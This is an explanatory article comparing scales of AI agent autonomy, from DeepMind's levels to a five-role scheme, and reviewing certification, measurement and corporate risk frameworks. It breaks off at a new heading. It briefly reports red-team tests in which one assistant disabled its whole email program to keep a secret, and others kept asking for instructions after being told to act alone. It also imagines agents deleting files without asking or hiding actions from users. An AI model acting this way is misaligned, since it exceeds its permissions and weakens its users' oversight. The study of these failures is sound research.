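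Role names can also mix capability back into a scale of autonomy, a complaint Zheng and colleagues make about analogies with human roles in general. Level 4 is a good example, because "expert" describes skill, and a human expert may still need approval for every decision. The DeepMind paper's example of this level is scientific discovery, such as protein folding. AlphaFold is very good at predicting protein structures, but it does so when a scientist gives it a sequence, which matches the definition of a consultant at Level 2. "Expert" is also the name of Level 3 on the performance scale, so readers have to check which scale a writer means.

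The word "agent" causes a different confusion because companies now use it much more broadly. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". A coding agent that stops for approval before each command is an agent in the ordinary sense, but it is far below Level 5.

### Full autonomy and asking for help

Level 5 has no stated role for a person, but an agent at this level is still expected to know when to consult people. This is because "Levels of AGI" counts knowing when to ask a person for clarification or help, along with learning new tasks, among the key prerequisites for generality.

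The two ideas are compatible if "fully autonomous" means that nobody has to supervise the agent and it decides for itself when to involve someone. A good lawyer, for example, sends letters without having the client check each one, but phones the client before accepting a settlement. Under this definition, Level 5 covers very different arrangements, since one agent might contact its user twice a day and another twice a year. The first has less autonomy, but the scale puts both at Level 5.

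It is also unclear whether the user of a Level 5 agent can overrule it. Reuth Mirsky's *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) distinguishes the two cases on its own scale from L0 to L5. An L4 agent has full autonomy that a human can override, and an L5 agent has full autonomy in all conditions.

Knowing when to ask seems to be a separate skill from doing the work. The company Scale AI tested this skill in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which gives agents programming and database tasks with incomplete or ambiguous instructions. The score combines the proportion of an agent's questions that were useful with the proportion of real obstacles it asked about, so an agent cannot do well by asking about everything.

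The leading models of April 2026 solved complex tasks when they had all the information, but when they had to decide whether to ask for it, none recovered more than a fraction of that performance. Some agents were confidently wrong and didn't notice that information was missing. Others recognised that they were uncertain but made mistakes anyway, or asked questions too broad to help. However, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with a reward for asking well got better at both asking and finishing tasks, and the improvement carried over from one type of task to the other.

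Even an agent that knew its own limits perfectly would need to know something about its user to decide when to ask for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies managers who run several agents at once and can answer only one question at a time. An agent that lacks a detail about an order, for example, can ask the manager or search the records of earlier orders. A successful search avoids interrupting the manager, who can then give more attention to the other agents. The right choice for the same agent can therefore vary with how busy the manager is and what the other agents need.

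### Assistants that came early

The paper's only example of Level 5 was the autonomous personal assistant. By early 2026, people were running software that at least resembled one. OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects a language model to a user's messages, files and other tools, and keeps the model running around the clock. For *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues set up six of these assistants with email accounts and unrestricted access to the command line of their own virtual machines. Twenty researchers then spent two weeks using them and trying to make them fail.

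Every 30 minutes the software prompted each assistant to go through a checklist and deal with anything that needed attention, so the assistants could act without waiting for a request. They rarely used this freedom to pursue a goal by themselves. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Faults in the scheduling software may explain part of this, but the pattern continued after an upgrade.

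At other times, the assistants acted when they should have asked first. One assistant had to keep a secret but had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone.

Shapira and colleagues, who include Mirsky, placed the assistants at L2 on Mirsky's scale. The assistants could carry out subtasks alone, but they could not reliably recognise when a task exceeded their competence and hand it over, which L3 requires. They are harder to place on the DeepMind scale. Their owners had given them nearly the freedom of a Level 5 agent, but much of the time they acted like a consultant, waiting to be asked. The researchers were looking for failures in models from early 2026, so their results cannot show how often such assistants fail in ordinary use.

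Coding agents are a better test of the forecast. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* cites usage evidence that people working with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, assign tasks to several agents at once, follow their progress in separate threads, and step in to clarify, review or correct. This is close to Level 4, where the AI leads and the person gives guidance. The DeepMind researchers thought Level 4 would become likely with Expert AGI, two steps above the Emerging AGI of 2023.

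Researchers and executives disagree about whether AI has reached AGI of any kind. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses a well-educated adult as its standard, scored GPT-4 at 27 percent and GPT-5 at 57 percent. In May 2026, Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive, called agents a "practice run" for AGI, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026). By September, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had declared that AGI was here. Shane Legg, a co-author of the DeepMind scales, thought the announcement premature and still gave "minimal AGI" a 50 percent chance by 2028, according to a Financial Times report relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

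If Legg is right, something close to Level 4 autonomy arrived in coding before the general capability that he and his co-authors had paired with it. Their remark about uneven development could explain this, since a system can be an expert programmer but mediocre elsewhere, and people give it more autonomy in programming. This is plausible, but it would also explain almost any other early arrival, so the pairing with overall AGI levels predicts little. A coding agent's record on code is a better guide than its overall AGI level to how much freedom it should have.

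### Criticism and later revisions

The forecasts are also difficult to check because the paper has no test for AGI. *AGI Defined*, a commentary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, objected that the main scale did not include a list of tasks or a method for choosing them. The DeepMind researchers left these out deliberately because they considered a benchmark too complex to settle in one paper and wanted people from many organisations and disciplines to contribute.

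Later work at Google DeepMind has concentrated on capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) renamed the "Virtuoso" level "Exceptional", and Morris and colleagues adopted the change in their September 2025 revision, which still rates the language models of September 2023. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe from the original team, went further. It calls the levels a first step and proposes comparing AI with a representative sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. This produces a profile of strengths and weaknesses, which suits uneven systems better than a single level does.

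The newer paper has no autonomy scale, but one of its ten faculties, metacognition, is directly relevant to Level 5. Metacognition includes knowing one's limitations, judging how likely one is to be right, and noticing one's errors. An agent needs these abilities to know when to ask. Burnell and colleagues report that existing benchmarks for metacognition have large gaps.

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of agents that organisations build for themselves, cites the DeepMind levels along with Sheridan's scale and the driving levels, but it rates an agent's autonomy by the five levels named after the user's role. A risk manager can find out whether employees direct an agent, approve its actions or only watch it, which is probably easier than deciding whether the agent is a collaborator or an expert.

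## Five levels named after the user's role

The five user roles come from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University published in July 2025. Kevin Feng, David McDonald and Amy Zhang of the University of Washington wrote it for developers deciding how much an agent should do without its user. The user is an operator at Level 1, a collaborator at Level 2, a consultant at Level 3, an approver at Level 4 and an observer at Level 5.

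The user in this scheme is whoever makes the first request, which can be another AI agent. If a person asks a chatbot a medical question and the chatbot passes it to a specialist medical agent, the person is the chatbot's user and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. The medical agent does not become a user by asking the chatbot to clarify something, because the chatbot made the first request.

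### Autonomy, agency and capability

Feng and colleagues distinguish autonomy from both capability and agency, the latter of which people often confuse with autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. They use "intention" loosely to mean whatever prompts an action, so that it can apply to software. Autonomy depends on how involved the user is, from direct control to light supervision.

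An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency but high autonomy if it runs in the background of an app and does thousands of sums with nobody watching. An agent that has many tools but keeps stopping for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

This gives developers two separate ways to limit an agent. A company worried about an agent's purchases could cut off the agent's access to the payment system, which lowers its agency, or make the agent ask the user before paying, which lowers its autonomy. Asking still allows useful purchases, which cutting off access would prevent, but it takes up the user's time and works only if the user checks each request carefully.

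The essay's central claim is that autonomy is a design decision. With the same model, tools and environment, a developer can build an agent for any of the five levels by changing what the interface lets the user do and when the agent stops to ask.

Feng and colleagues contrast this with two earlier frameworks, which they read as suggesting that powerful AI makes for effective agents only at the higher levels. One is *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, whose levels rise as the user provides less input and the developers write less of the code. The other is by Morris and colleagues at DeepMind. Feng and colleagues overstate the contrast with this one, because it also lets people give a capable system little autonomy. The two groups do disagree about whether a weak agent can have a lot of autonomy.

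The claim is right about lowering autonomy, since a developer can always make a capable agent ask more often. Raising autonomy is harder, because the agent may not be good enough to work well at the level the developer chooses. A Level 3 agent has to know what its user can contribute and when to ask for it, and a Level 4 agent has to recognise which actions are consequential. Feng and colleagues list both as open questions. Morris and colleagues also thought that their top three levels might work well only if the AI had certain skills, such as knowing when to ask for help and understanding what people think.

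A definition based on design also leaves out what an agent does against its design. *The Autonomous Agency Scale* (2026) objects that DeepMind's autonomy levels describe people's deployment choices rather than a system's capacity to direct itself. The objection applies at least as strongly to the user roles. It matters little to a developer choosing an interface, who has to decide the user's intended role, but it matters more to an auditor. If developers built an agent to ask before deleting files, and it sometimes deletes them without asking, its official level is too low.

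Two scales for AI in science differ in whether they separate autonomy from capability. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) defines its levels by what an agent can do in areas such as reasoning, forming hypotheses and running experiments. The agent's weakest area sets its level, so an agent with Level 3 skill in experiments but Level 2 skill in reasoning is at Level 2. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) defines its levels by how much people intervene in the research, and recommends reporting capability separately, along with reliability, risk and the importance of the discoveries. An agent that gets better at its work can rise on the biomedical scale even if people supervise it exactly as before, but it rises on the 2026 scale only if they intervene less.

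### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues illustrate their levels with one agent and one request. The agent shares a computer with its user and can operate the graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents. The user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the US economy since the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

As an operator, the user plans everything and the agent helps on demand. The user decides to read reports first and look at data later. When the user opens a search engine, the agent suggests queries. It summarises a report when the user clicks a button, and offers to complete lines of code once the user starts charting a dataset. The agent may suggest ideas but acts on them only after the user agrees. The user makes judgements such as which source to trust, and keeps control throughout, so never has to take it back. The essay's examples are ChatGPT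 Canvas, Microsoft Copilot and IdeaSynth, a research tool for developing ideas. It recommends Level 1 for people who are learning a skill and for expert work in which a mistake could have serious consequences or raise legal questions.

A collaborator shares the planning with the agent. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. For example, the agent reads and summarises reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data, and both can add their findings to a shared document. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. The user can rewrite anything the agent produces and take over its work at any point, for instance if it repeats the same search endlessly or invents references. Feng and colleagues place OpenAI's Operator at this level, along with two research systems, Co-Gym and Cocoa, the second of which Feng and Zhang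 helped build.

At Level 3 the agent does most of the planning and the work, and consults the user. For example, it proposes to survey the literature, read a few works closely, form research questions and then collect data. The user asks to see the questions before any data work begins, so the agent removes data collection from its plan. The user may be unable to edit the agent's work or take it over, but can comment on the document, pause the agent, and have it redo a step. The agent asks which parts of the literature to explore further, checks its references with the user, and requests sign-in details that only the user has. The products given as examples are Google's Gemini Deep Research, Replit Agent and GitHub's Copilot agent, so products called Copilot appear at both Level 1 and Level 3.

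An approver hears from the agent much less. Before the work starts, the user can list actions that need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent displays its plan but does not ask for comments. It ignores articles it cannot open and chooses its own datasets. If an analysis tool needs an API key (a code that gives software access to an online service), the agent stops, and it changes the analysis if the user does not provide one. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual document in bullet points and waits for confirmation, whereas a Level 3 agent might have asked what the user wanted from the report. The examples at this level are Manus, a general assistant, and the coding agents SWE-agent and Devin.

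The question about bullet points fits the definition of Level 4 poorly. A Level 4 agent is supposed to contact the user, who acts as approver, only when it cannot continue alone or is about to do something consequential. Choosing a report's format meets neither condition. Even in the essay's own example, consulting the user is hard to keep separate from seeking approval.

At Level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the activity log or press an emergency off switch but cannot comment. The agent changes its plan as it meets obstacles, downloads government data, writes code for the charts and rewrites the report several times. The essay lists only two systems at this level, both from research: Voyager, which plays Minecraft, and The AI Scientist, which tries to automate scientific discovery. It says the risks may outweigh the benefits in most cases, because small errors can build up over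 many steps. It adds that Level 5 may be justified in a closed environment that cannot affect the outside world, or where the material is so complicated that the user's corrections would make the result worse.

Feng and colleagues assigned the products to levels based on public releases and demonstrations as of June 2025. A product's level can change whenever its maker adds a setting, so the list illustrates the definitions better than it describes what these products do now.

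### Role names that switch sides

The user roles share two names with DeepMind's scale, including "consultant", which DeepMind uses for an AI that responds when a person asks it something. In the 2025 essay, the consultant is the user, and a Level 3 agent asks them questions.

"Collaborator" causes a milder problem because it describes the user and the agent equally well. DeepMind uses the term for Level 3. The 2025 essay uses it for Level 2, as does *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents*, where scientists and agents refine hypotheses together. OpenAI's Operator adds to the confusion because its name describes the AI that operates a browser. Feng and colleagues explain in a footnote that the product does not belong at their operator level.

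The table sets the three scales side by side. Its matches are approximate, because only the 1978 scale rates single decisions.

| User's role, 2025 | Nearest levels on the 1978 scale | Nearest level on DeepMind's scale, which names the AI's role |
|---|---|---|
| No equivalent | No equivalent | 0, no AI |
| 1, operator | 1 to 5: the person decides, with or without suggestions, and the computer helps to carry out the decision | 1, tool, or 2, consultant |
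| 2, collaborator | No single level: about 1 for tasks the user keeps and 7 for tasks the agent does and reports | 3, collaborator |
| 3, consultant | About 5 for the plan and 7 for most of the work | 4, expert |
| 4, approver | 5 for actions that need approval and 7 for the rest | Between 4, expert, and 5, agent |
| No equivalent | 6: the computer tells the person in plenty of time to stop it | No equivalent |
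| 5, observer | 8: the computer acts, and the person can find out what it did | 5, agent, but with no way to ask for help |

*Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* interprets the original scale to mean that the computer carries out the person's decision even at level 1, so the operator row begins there. An operator who highlights a phrase and tells the agent to search for it uses the agent in much the same way.

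Consultant and approver look almost identical in the 1978 column, but the agent asks them different kinds of questions. A consultant gets open questions, such as which topics deserve more attention, while an approver is mostly asked to say yes or no. Sheridan and Verplank's scale could not describe this difference because it had no level at which the computer asks a person for knowledge or preferences.

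The 1978 scale makes finer distinctions about reporting, at levels 7 to 10. Only one of the five user roles is for someone who watches, on the assumption that the agent keeps a log. An agent that hides some of its actions from its user would be at level 9 or 10 on the 1978 scale but would match none of the five roles.

The top levels of the two AI scales also differ. Morris and colleagues expected a fully autonomous agent to consult people when appropriate, while an agent at the 2025 essay's top level, where the user is an observer, has no way to consult anyone. A personal assistant that runs a household's finances and phones its owner only before selling the house could be at DeepMind's Level 5, but it would be at Level 4 in the 2025 essay, with its owner as approver.

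### No role for someone with a veto

None of the five roles matches level 6 of the 1978 scale, where the computer announces what it will do and goes ahead unless the person objects. An approver's agent waits for an answer, so the action does not happen if the user says nothing. An observer's agent does go ahead unless the user intervenes, but it does not have to announce its actions in advance, and the off switch stops everything instead of one action.

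*Plan or not* (2014) describes a search-and-rescue experiment that shows how much this default matters. A person worked with a remote robot and could see its surroundings only through its cameras. After each action, the robot's interface beeped and gave the person ten seconds to choose the next one. If the person didn't answer in time, the version of the robot that could plan carried out the next action in its plan, while the version that couldn't plan kept waiting.

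The waiting robot needs a person to choose each action, so its user is an operator. The planning robot is harder to place because its user can redirect it after every action, as a collaborator can, but it can also finish the job without help, as an observer's agent does. On the 1978 scale it is close to level 6, if ten seconds is enough time for someone watching through its camera to respond.

The email assistant that sends each draft after thirty seconds unless its user cancels has the same problem. Its maker could call the user an approver, because the user can reject a draft, or an observer, because the assistant doesn't need an answer to send it. A separate role between approver and observer, for a user who can object in time, would fill this gap. Its definition would have to require that the user get notice and enough time to respond, as the 1978 wording did.

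### Robotics as a source, but not Sheridan

The missing veto may be related to the essay's sources. The published version lists 46 references and the accompanying PDF lists 44. Neither list includes the driving levels or anything by Sheridan, Verplank, Parasuraman or the researchers who argued against levels after the US defence review of 2012.

Feng and colleagues draw instead on robotics. They start from a definition of autonomy as the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator, which they credit to George Bekey's 2005 book *Autonomous Robots* and a 2024 taxonomy of robot autonomy by Kim, Anthis and Sebo. They then replace the human operator with a user, who may be an AI, and define autonomy by how the agent is designed to operate rather than by what it is able to do. They credit the DeepMind paper with the idea of describing autonomy from the human side.

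That paper cites the 1978 report and the 2000 paper with the short list, so the essay is indirectly connected to Sheridan. The 1978 report could have influenced the essay without being cited, and an approver closely resembles the person at level 5 of the report's scale. But the essay does not discuss how its levels relate to the older ones, or answer the known objections to levels. Readers who first see the five roles in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, which cites the older scales beside them, might assume that Feng, McDonald and Zhang built on all of those scales.

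### Do control, contact and responsibility fall together?

Feng and colleagues write that the user and agent communicate most at Level 2. Contact therefore increases from Level 1, where an operator may work for an hour without needing the agent, and declines after Level 2. A reader who saw only the single scale might expect the user's part to shrink in every respect as the level rises.

The amount of contact also depends on the task. An approver's agent that meets no obstacles may finish the job without contacting its user. If it runs into twenty login screens, it may interrupt its user more often than a Level 3 agent that asks for advice three times.

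Control declines more steadily. A collaborator can take over the agent's work, while a consultant may only be able to pause it and request changes. An approver can refuse particular actions, and an observer can only shut the agent down. These are minimum controls, and a developer may add others. An agent that consults its user every ten minutes but does not let the user edit anything is at Level 3. An agent that works alone for days in a document the user can rewrite at any time resembles Level 4 in how rarely it consults the user and Level 2 in how easily the user can take over.

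The coding agent that plans a whole job but needs approval for every command is just as hard to place among the user roles. Its planning suggests Level 4, but its permission prompts suggest Level 1, where the agent needs an invocation or approval before it acts. Users can create this mixture themselves, because a Level 4 agent lets them choose which actions need approval, and they can choose all of them.

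Shneiderman objected to this kind of trade-off in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, where he called the one-dimensional levels "mind-limiting" because they allow more automation only with less human control. Separating capability from autonomy addresses part of his objection, since a developer can give an operator a very capable agent. But the five roles have no clear place for a product that does nearly all the work and also gives its user extensive control.

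Some of the difficulty comes from the word "involvement", which covers both contact and control. Robotics researchers have separated the two. *An extended framework for characterizing social robots* (2019) defines a social robot's autonomy by how far it can operate without outside intervention, and deliberately avoids the word "interaction". A robot can talk to people all day without being less autonomous. Similarly, when an AI tutor chooses every exercise, the pupil is constantly involved in answering questions but does not control the tutor.

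The best defence of the essay's order is that it ranks agents by their reasons for contacting the user. At Level 2, a collaborator's agent contacts the user continually as part of shared work, as well as when it wants advice, is stuck or needs permission. A consultant's agent does so only when it wants advice, is stuck or needs permission, and an approver's agent only when it is stuck or needs permission. An observer's agent never contacts the user. Each step from Level 2 to Level 5 therefore removes a reason for contact, which makes the order consistent. Level 1 fits less well, because there the user usually contacts the agent. On this reading, the user's power to take over would be a separate fact about an agent, which a developer could state alongside the level.

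It is even harder to tell from a level who is responsible, partly because "responsible" has two meanings. Feng and colleagues write that Level 3 shifts more responsibility onto the agent, meaning that the agent does more of the planning and the work. In the other sense, being responsible means answering for the result. People still have to do that, and it may be easier to identify them at Level 4 than at Level 3. A Level 4 approver who agrees to a $5,000 payment has made one identifiable decision, while a Level 3 consultant who has commented on four drafts of a plan has influenced much of the work without clearly deciding any of it. At Level 5 the user could not have corrected a mistake, so much of the blame would reasonably fall on whoever chose not to let the user intervene.

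These differences matter when an organisation attaches rules to the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* calls for more rigorous governance as the level rises. That makes sense if the main danger is unnoticed errors, because an agent that rarely checks with its user gives the user fewer chances to notice them. It is less convincing if the main danger is errors that the user notices but cannot fix directly, which are more likely with a Level 3 agent that allows no edits than with a Level 4 agent whose user can take over.

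The rule also needs to account for who the user is. If a medical agent acts only on a chatbot's instructions, the chatbot is its operator and the medical agent is at Level 1, even if no person reads their exchanges. A risk manager would also need to look at the chatbot's level to find out how much human oversight the medical agent has.

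## Certifying and measuring an agent's level

Outsiders have little way to check a developer's claim that an agent is at Level 3. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* proposes an autonomy certificate, a digital document in which an outside body states the highest level at which an agent may operate. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as the AI evaluator METR, or a company. The closest parallel Feng and colleagues found is the security certificate that Cloudflare offers to websites that meet basic requirements.

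### What a certificate would cover

The developer would submit a working agent and an "autonomy case", an argument that the agent behaves at a given level and no higher. It is modeled on the safety case, in which engineers set out what a system must do to count as safe, the evidence that it does so, and the conditions under which the argument holds. The outside body would then run its own private tests. It would issue the certificate if the results matched the case, and otherwise ask for a revised agent or case.

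A certificate applies to one combination of model, prompts and tools in one environment, just as a driving level applies under specified conditions. It lapses if any of these changes. A new tool for editing a database, for example, creates new situations in which the agent might need approval. The developer would then have to apply again, which would mean every month for a company that updates its model monthly, though the issuer could deal with small changes quickly.

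The certificate would be part of the agent's metadata, where other developers and other agents could read it. This would help people who combine agents from different companies. A team of only Level 1 agents would wait for instructions, while a team of Level 5 agents might communicate so little that nobody could steer it. Evaluators could also use the level to decide what to focus on, examining long-term planning in a Level 4 or 5 agent and how a Level 2 or 3 agent asks for feedback.

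Feng and colleagues also hope that certificates would improve AI companies' safety frameworks, under which companies often test whether a model can complete a dangerous task, such as earning its own money, without help. If a Level 4 agent fails such a test only because it needs an approval that a user can give with one click, it is about as risky as a Level 5 agent that passes. This is a good argument against pass-or-fail tests, but it also makes a certificate capped at Level 4 weak evidence of safety.

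A proposal already exists for part of the technical format. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026), an individual draft for an internet standard, adds an agent's trust level, capabilities and limits on delegation to a standard type of digital certificate, along with a way to revoke it. However, a trust level is not a user role, and issuers would still need a way to measure autonomy.

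### Adding help until the agent passes

Most tests of agents measure how many tasks an agent completes. Feng and colleagues argue that this cannot determine an agent's level, because a developer can build the same capable agent to operate at any level. They propose an "assisted evaluation" instead, in which a standby user, a person or another AI, records the help they give the agent.

1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a threshold score, and the agent attempts the tasks alone. If it reaches the threshold, it is at Level 5.
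2. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who approves or rejects its actions, as at Level 4.
3. If it still falls short, the user also gives advice and preferences, as at Level 3. The user becomes more involved in each round until the agent passes.
4. The tester uses the record of the help given in the successful round to assign the level.

Placing an agent at Level 1 takes five rounds, so testers can save money by starting at the level they expect and adding or removing help from there.

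The table gives an example with invented numbers. The threshold is 80 percent, and the two agents differ only in their underlying model.

| Round | Help from the user | Agent with the original model | Agent with a stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 62% | 85% |
| 2 | Approvals and rejections | 74% | Not needed |
| 3 | Advice and preferences as well | 83% | Not needed |
| **Result** | | **Level 3** | **Level 5** |

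Nobody has changed the interface, the rules for when the agent asks, or what the user can do. If autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, the two agents should have the same level. The test puts them two levels apart because one model is better at the tasks, so here it measures capability. The result also depends on the tester's threshold. The original agent would be at Level 4 with a threshold of 70 percent and at Level 5 with a threshold of 60 percent.

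Some design decisions do affect an agent's level in the test. Suppose the software blocks every purchase until the user approves it, and a quarter of the tasks require a purchase. Without a user, the agent cannot score above 75 percent no matter how good its model is, so it cannot reach Level 5. But a rule limits the agent's level in this way only if the agent cannot get past it alone. If a developer builds an agent to consult its user but lets it carry on when nobody answers, its level in the test will depend on its skill.

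The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If a developer takes the weaker agent and removes every way for a user to intervene except the off switch, the agent is by definition at Level 5 and a clear case of over-trust. But it scores 62 percent alone and fails the first round. The tester cannot run the second round without adding an approval button that the real product lacks. If the tester adds the missing controls, the agent is rated Level 3, which wrongly suggests that it consults its user.

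The difficulty arises because Feng and colleagues describe the help an agent requests and the least help it needs to succeed as if they were the same quantity. An agent that asks ten pointless questions requests a lot of help but needs none. Lassiter and Bent repeat the advice to measure requests, which fits the definition better. A tester could do this by giving the agent a user who answers every question, then counting and classifying the questions. The assisted evaluation would still be useful for finding out how much help an agent's users should expect to give.

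Other recent measures also differ in how far they separate autonomy from capability. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as a limit of capability. It groups tasks by complexity, calculates the agent's success rate in each group, and sets the agent's level at the highest complexity where that rate exceeds a threshold. This method varies the difficulty of the tasks and gives the agent no help, whereas the assisted evaluation varies the amount of help on the same tasks.

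*The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has an AI model read the record of a job and score the agent's autonomy. The score falls if the user had to correct or redirect the agent, but not if the agent asked for facts that only the user knew. This is fairer to agents that ask good questions, but mistakes still lower an agent's autonomy score.

*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026) suggests a measure that depends much more on design:

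$$R_H = \frac{N_{\text{gate}}}{N_{\text{decision}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{decision}}$ is the number of consequential decisions in a workflow, and $N_{\text{gate}}$ is the number of stops where a person must step in. A workflow with 20 such decisions and 5 such stops would have a rate of 0.25. A better model would not change the rate if the workflow stayed the same. A separate measure records how often the system completes its work. Someone still has to judge which decisions are consequential, and the rate does not show whether the person at each stop pays attention.

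### Scoring the code

A tester can also look for these stops in the agent's code. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tried this on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. They read the code that connects the language model to its tools and its user, without running the agents. They define autonomy as the ability to carry out decisions without human oversight. Their scores also cover the impact an agent could have, part of which Feng and colleagues would call agency.

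Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The last column gives their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if raters agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 if they always agree.

| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limits on internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the computer it runs on | 0.60 |
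| Orchestration | Agents interact in a fixed order | No limit on how long agents interact | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for users | No logs | 0.47 |

Some of this is easy to read from the code. AutoGen has a setting that determines whether an agent seeks human input after every step, only about when to finish, or never. Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy score on this attribute, and eight got it for actions. Most developers had kept the framework's default settings, which suggests that whoever chooses the defaults strongly influences how autonomous agents are. One exception was Composio, which repeatedly overrode the default that confines an agent's code to a protected container.

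Code inspection would give the two agents in the invented example the same score, because they differ only in their models. It therefore fits the idea of autonomy as a design decision better than the assisted evaluation does. It is also cheap and doesn't require running a potentially harmful agent.

Code inspection does not show how an agent behaves when it runs. A Level 3 agent has to judge when to consult its user, and that judgement may come from the model instead of the code around it. Feng and colleagues accept code inspection as a first step but object that it does not capture how the agent and user interact.

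Even the human-in-the-loop score can be hard to interpret. Cihon and colleagues found that two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG_Ollama, each had one sub-agent that involved a human, while the sub-agents doing the work never did. Yet Dream Team received the highest autonomy score on this attribute and GraphRAG_Ollama the lowest. Cihon and colleagues also could not say whether an agent that needs approval for each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools.

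Outsiders often cannot read an agent's code. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used agents, 23 of them fully closed source. It assigned levels from public information, without experimental testing, and most products covered a range. ChatGPT Agent covered Levels 2 to 4. HubSpot's Breeze was at Levels 1 to 3 while a business user set up a workflow, but at Level 5 once a change in the data could trigger that workflow automatically. A certificate that gave only the maximum would put Breeze at Level 5, which would be a useful warning but would leave out the lower levels during setup.

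### How organisations assigned levels in 2026

Organisations have started to use the five roles before there is a reliable test for them. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, published in July 2026, the assessor picks the role that fits best. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk, 3 and 4 as medium, and 5 as high. The assessor also scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as the sensitivity of its data and whether anyone can undo its actions.

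A single score of 3, or a Level 5 rating, puts the agent in the high-risk tier, so that many low scores can't hide one serious danger. A tool that advises doctors may be only at Level 1 or 2, but it belongs in the high-risk tier if it handles regulated data. Agents in that tier need controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and perhaps the board's approval, while low-risk agents need basic ones such as documentation and audit logs.

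In practice, the autonomy level has little effect on an agent's risk tier. Autonomy is one of the twelve dimensions, so most Level 5 agents would probably score a 3 on it and reach the high tier anyway. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* classifies seven typical agents, and in every case the highest dimension score is enough to determine the tier. The average score, which is supposed to separate low from medium risk, makes no difference either, because the average is 1 if every score is 1, and a single 2 already puts the agent in the medium tier.

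The scores are also subjective, as the framework's developers acknowledge. They define payments agents by their ability to carry out transactions, but give a typical one a 1 for its authority to act, which is the score for read-only or advisory systems. Full authority to execute transactions should score a 3, which would move the agent from medium to high risk. An independent check might catch this. The Responsible AI Institute, which runs TrustX, offers to validate an organisation's controls and issue a "trust badge". It resembles the outside body that Feng and colleagues had in mind, but it checks controls rather than capping the user's role.

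ExxonMobil's procedure handles the stronger model in the invented example better, because it has separate five-step scales for capability and permitted autonomy. Zheng and colleagues rate the company's data engineering agent at capability level 4, since it can break a request to find and fix gaps in the data into steps for other agents. They allow it only level 3 autonomy, under human supervision, because an uncontrolled repair job could corrupt other data. A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. It has level 3 capability but may only give advice, partly because nobody can undo a wrong decision about equipment once the equipment is down a well. A stronger model could therefore raise an agent's capability rating, but the agent's permitted autonomy would stay the same until reviewers changed it.

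Capability can also serve as evidence that an agent qualifies for a level. *Trust Before Autonomy* (2026) applies this idea to agents that analyse satellite images in a crisis, using the five user roles. If the user is an operator, the agent must say when no suitable image exists. If the user is a collaborator, the agent can draft a flood map for an analyst to edit, but must supply accuracy figures and a map of its uncertainty. The paper finds that existing evidence partly supports Levels 1 and 2 but does not support Level 4. It would allow Level 5 only for minor subtasks, such as screening images for cloud.

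The consulting firm Accenture is developing an actual certificate. Its *Agent Maturity* borrows the five role names from Feng and colleagues but treats a higher level as more mature, whereas they say more autonomy does not make a better agent. An AI model assigns the level by answering yes-or-no questions about the agent's description. All three questions for Level 3 assume that several agents are working together, so a single agent that consults its user well could fail to qualify. The sample certificate is valid for one year, but Feng and colleagues would have it lapse as soon as the agent got a new model or tool.

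Other organisations assess autonomy without using the five roles. Stanford's *Know Your Risks* requires staff to classify an AI system before deploying it, using autonomy as one of several factors, and to update the classification as the system's capabilities change. In *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, Reavis (2026), who runs the Cloud Security Alliance, proposes six levels for companies to use. A business owner could approve an agent at the second-lowest level, while an agent at the second-highest would need an executive's approval and perhaps weekly reviews. Reavis does not settle how an auditor would verify a claimed level. He insists that software must enforce the limits on an agent, because a policy that restricts it to test systems is meaningless if it can still reach the live ones.

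### Skill files that tell agents not to ask

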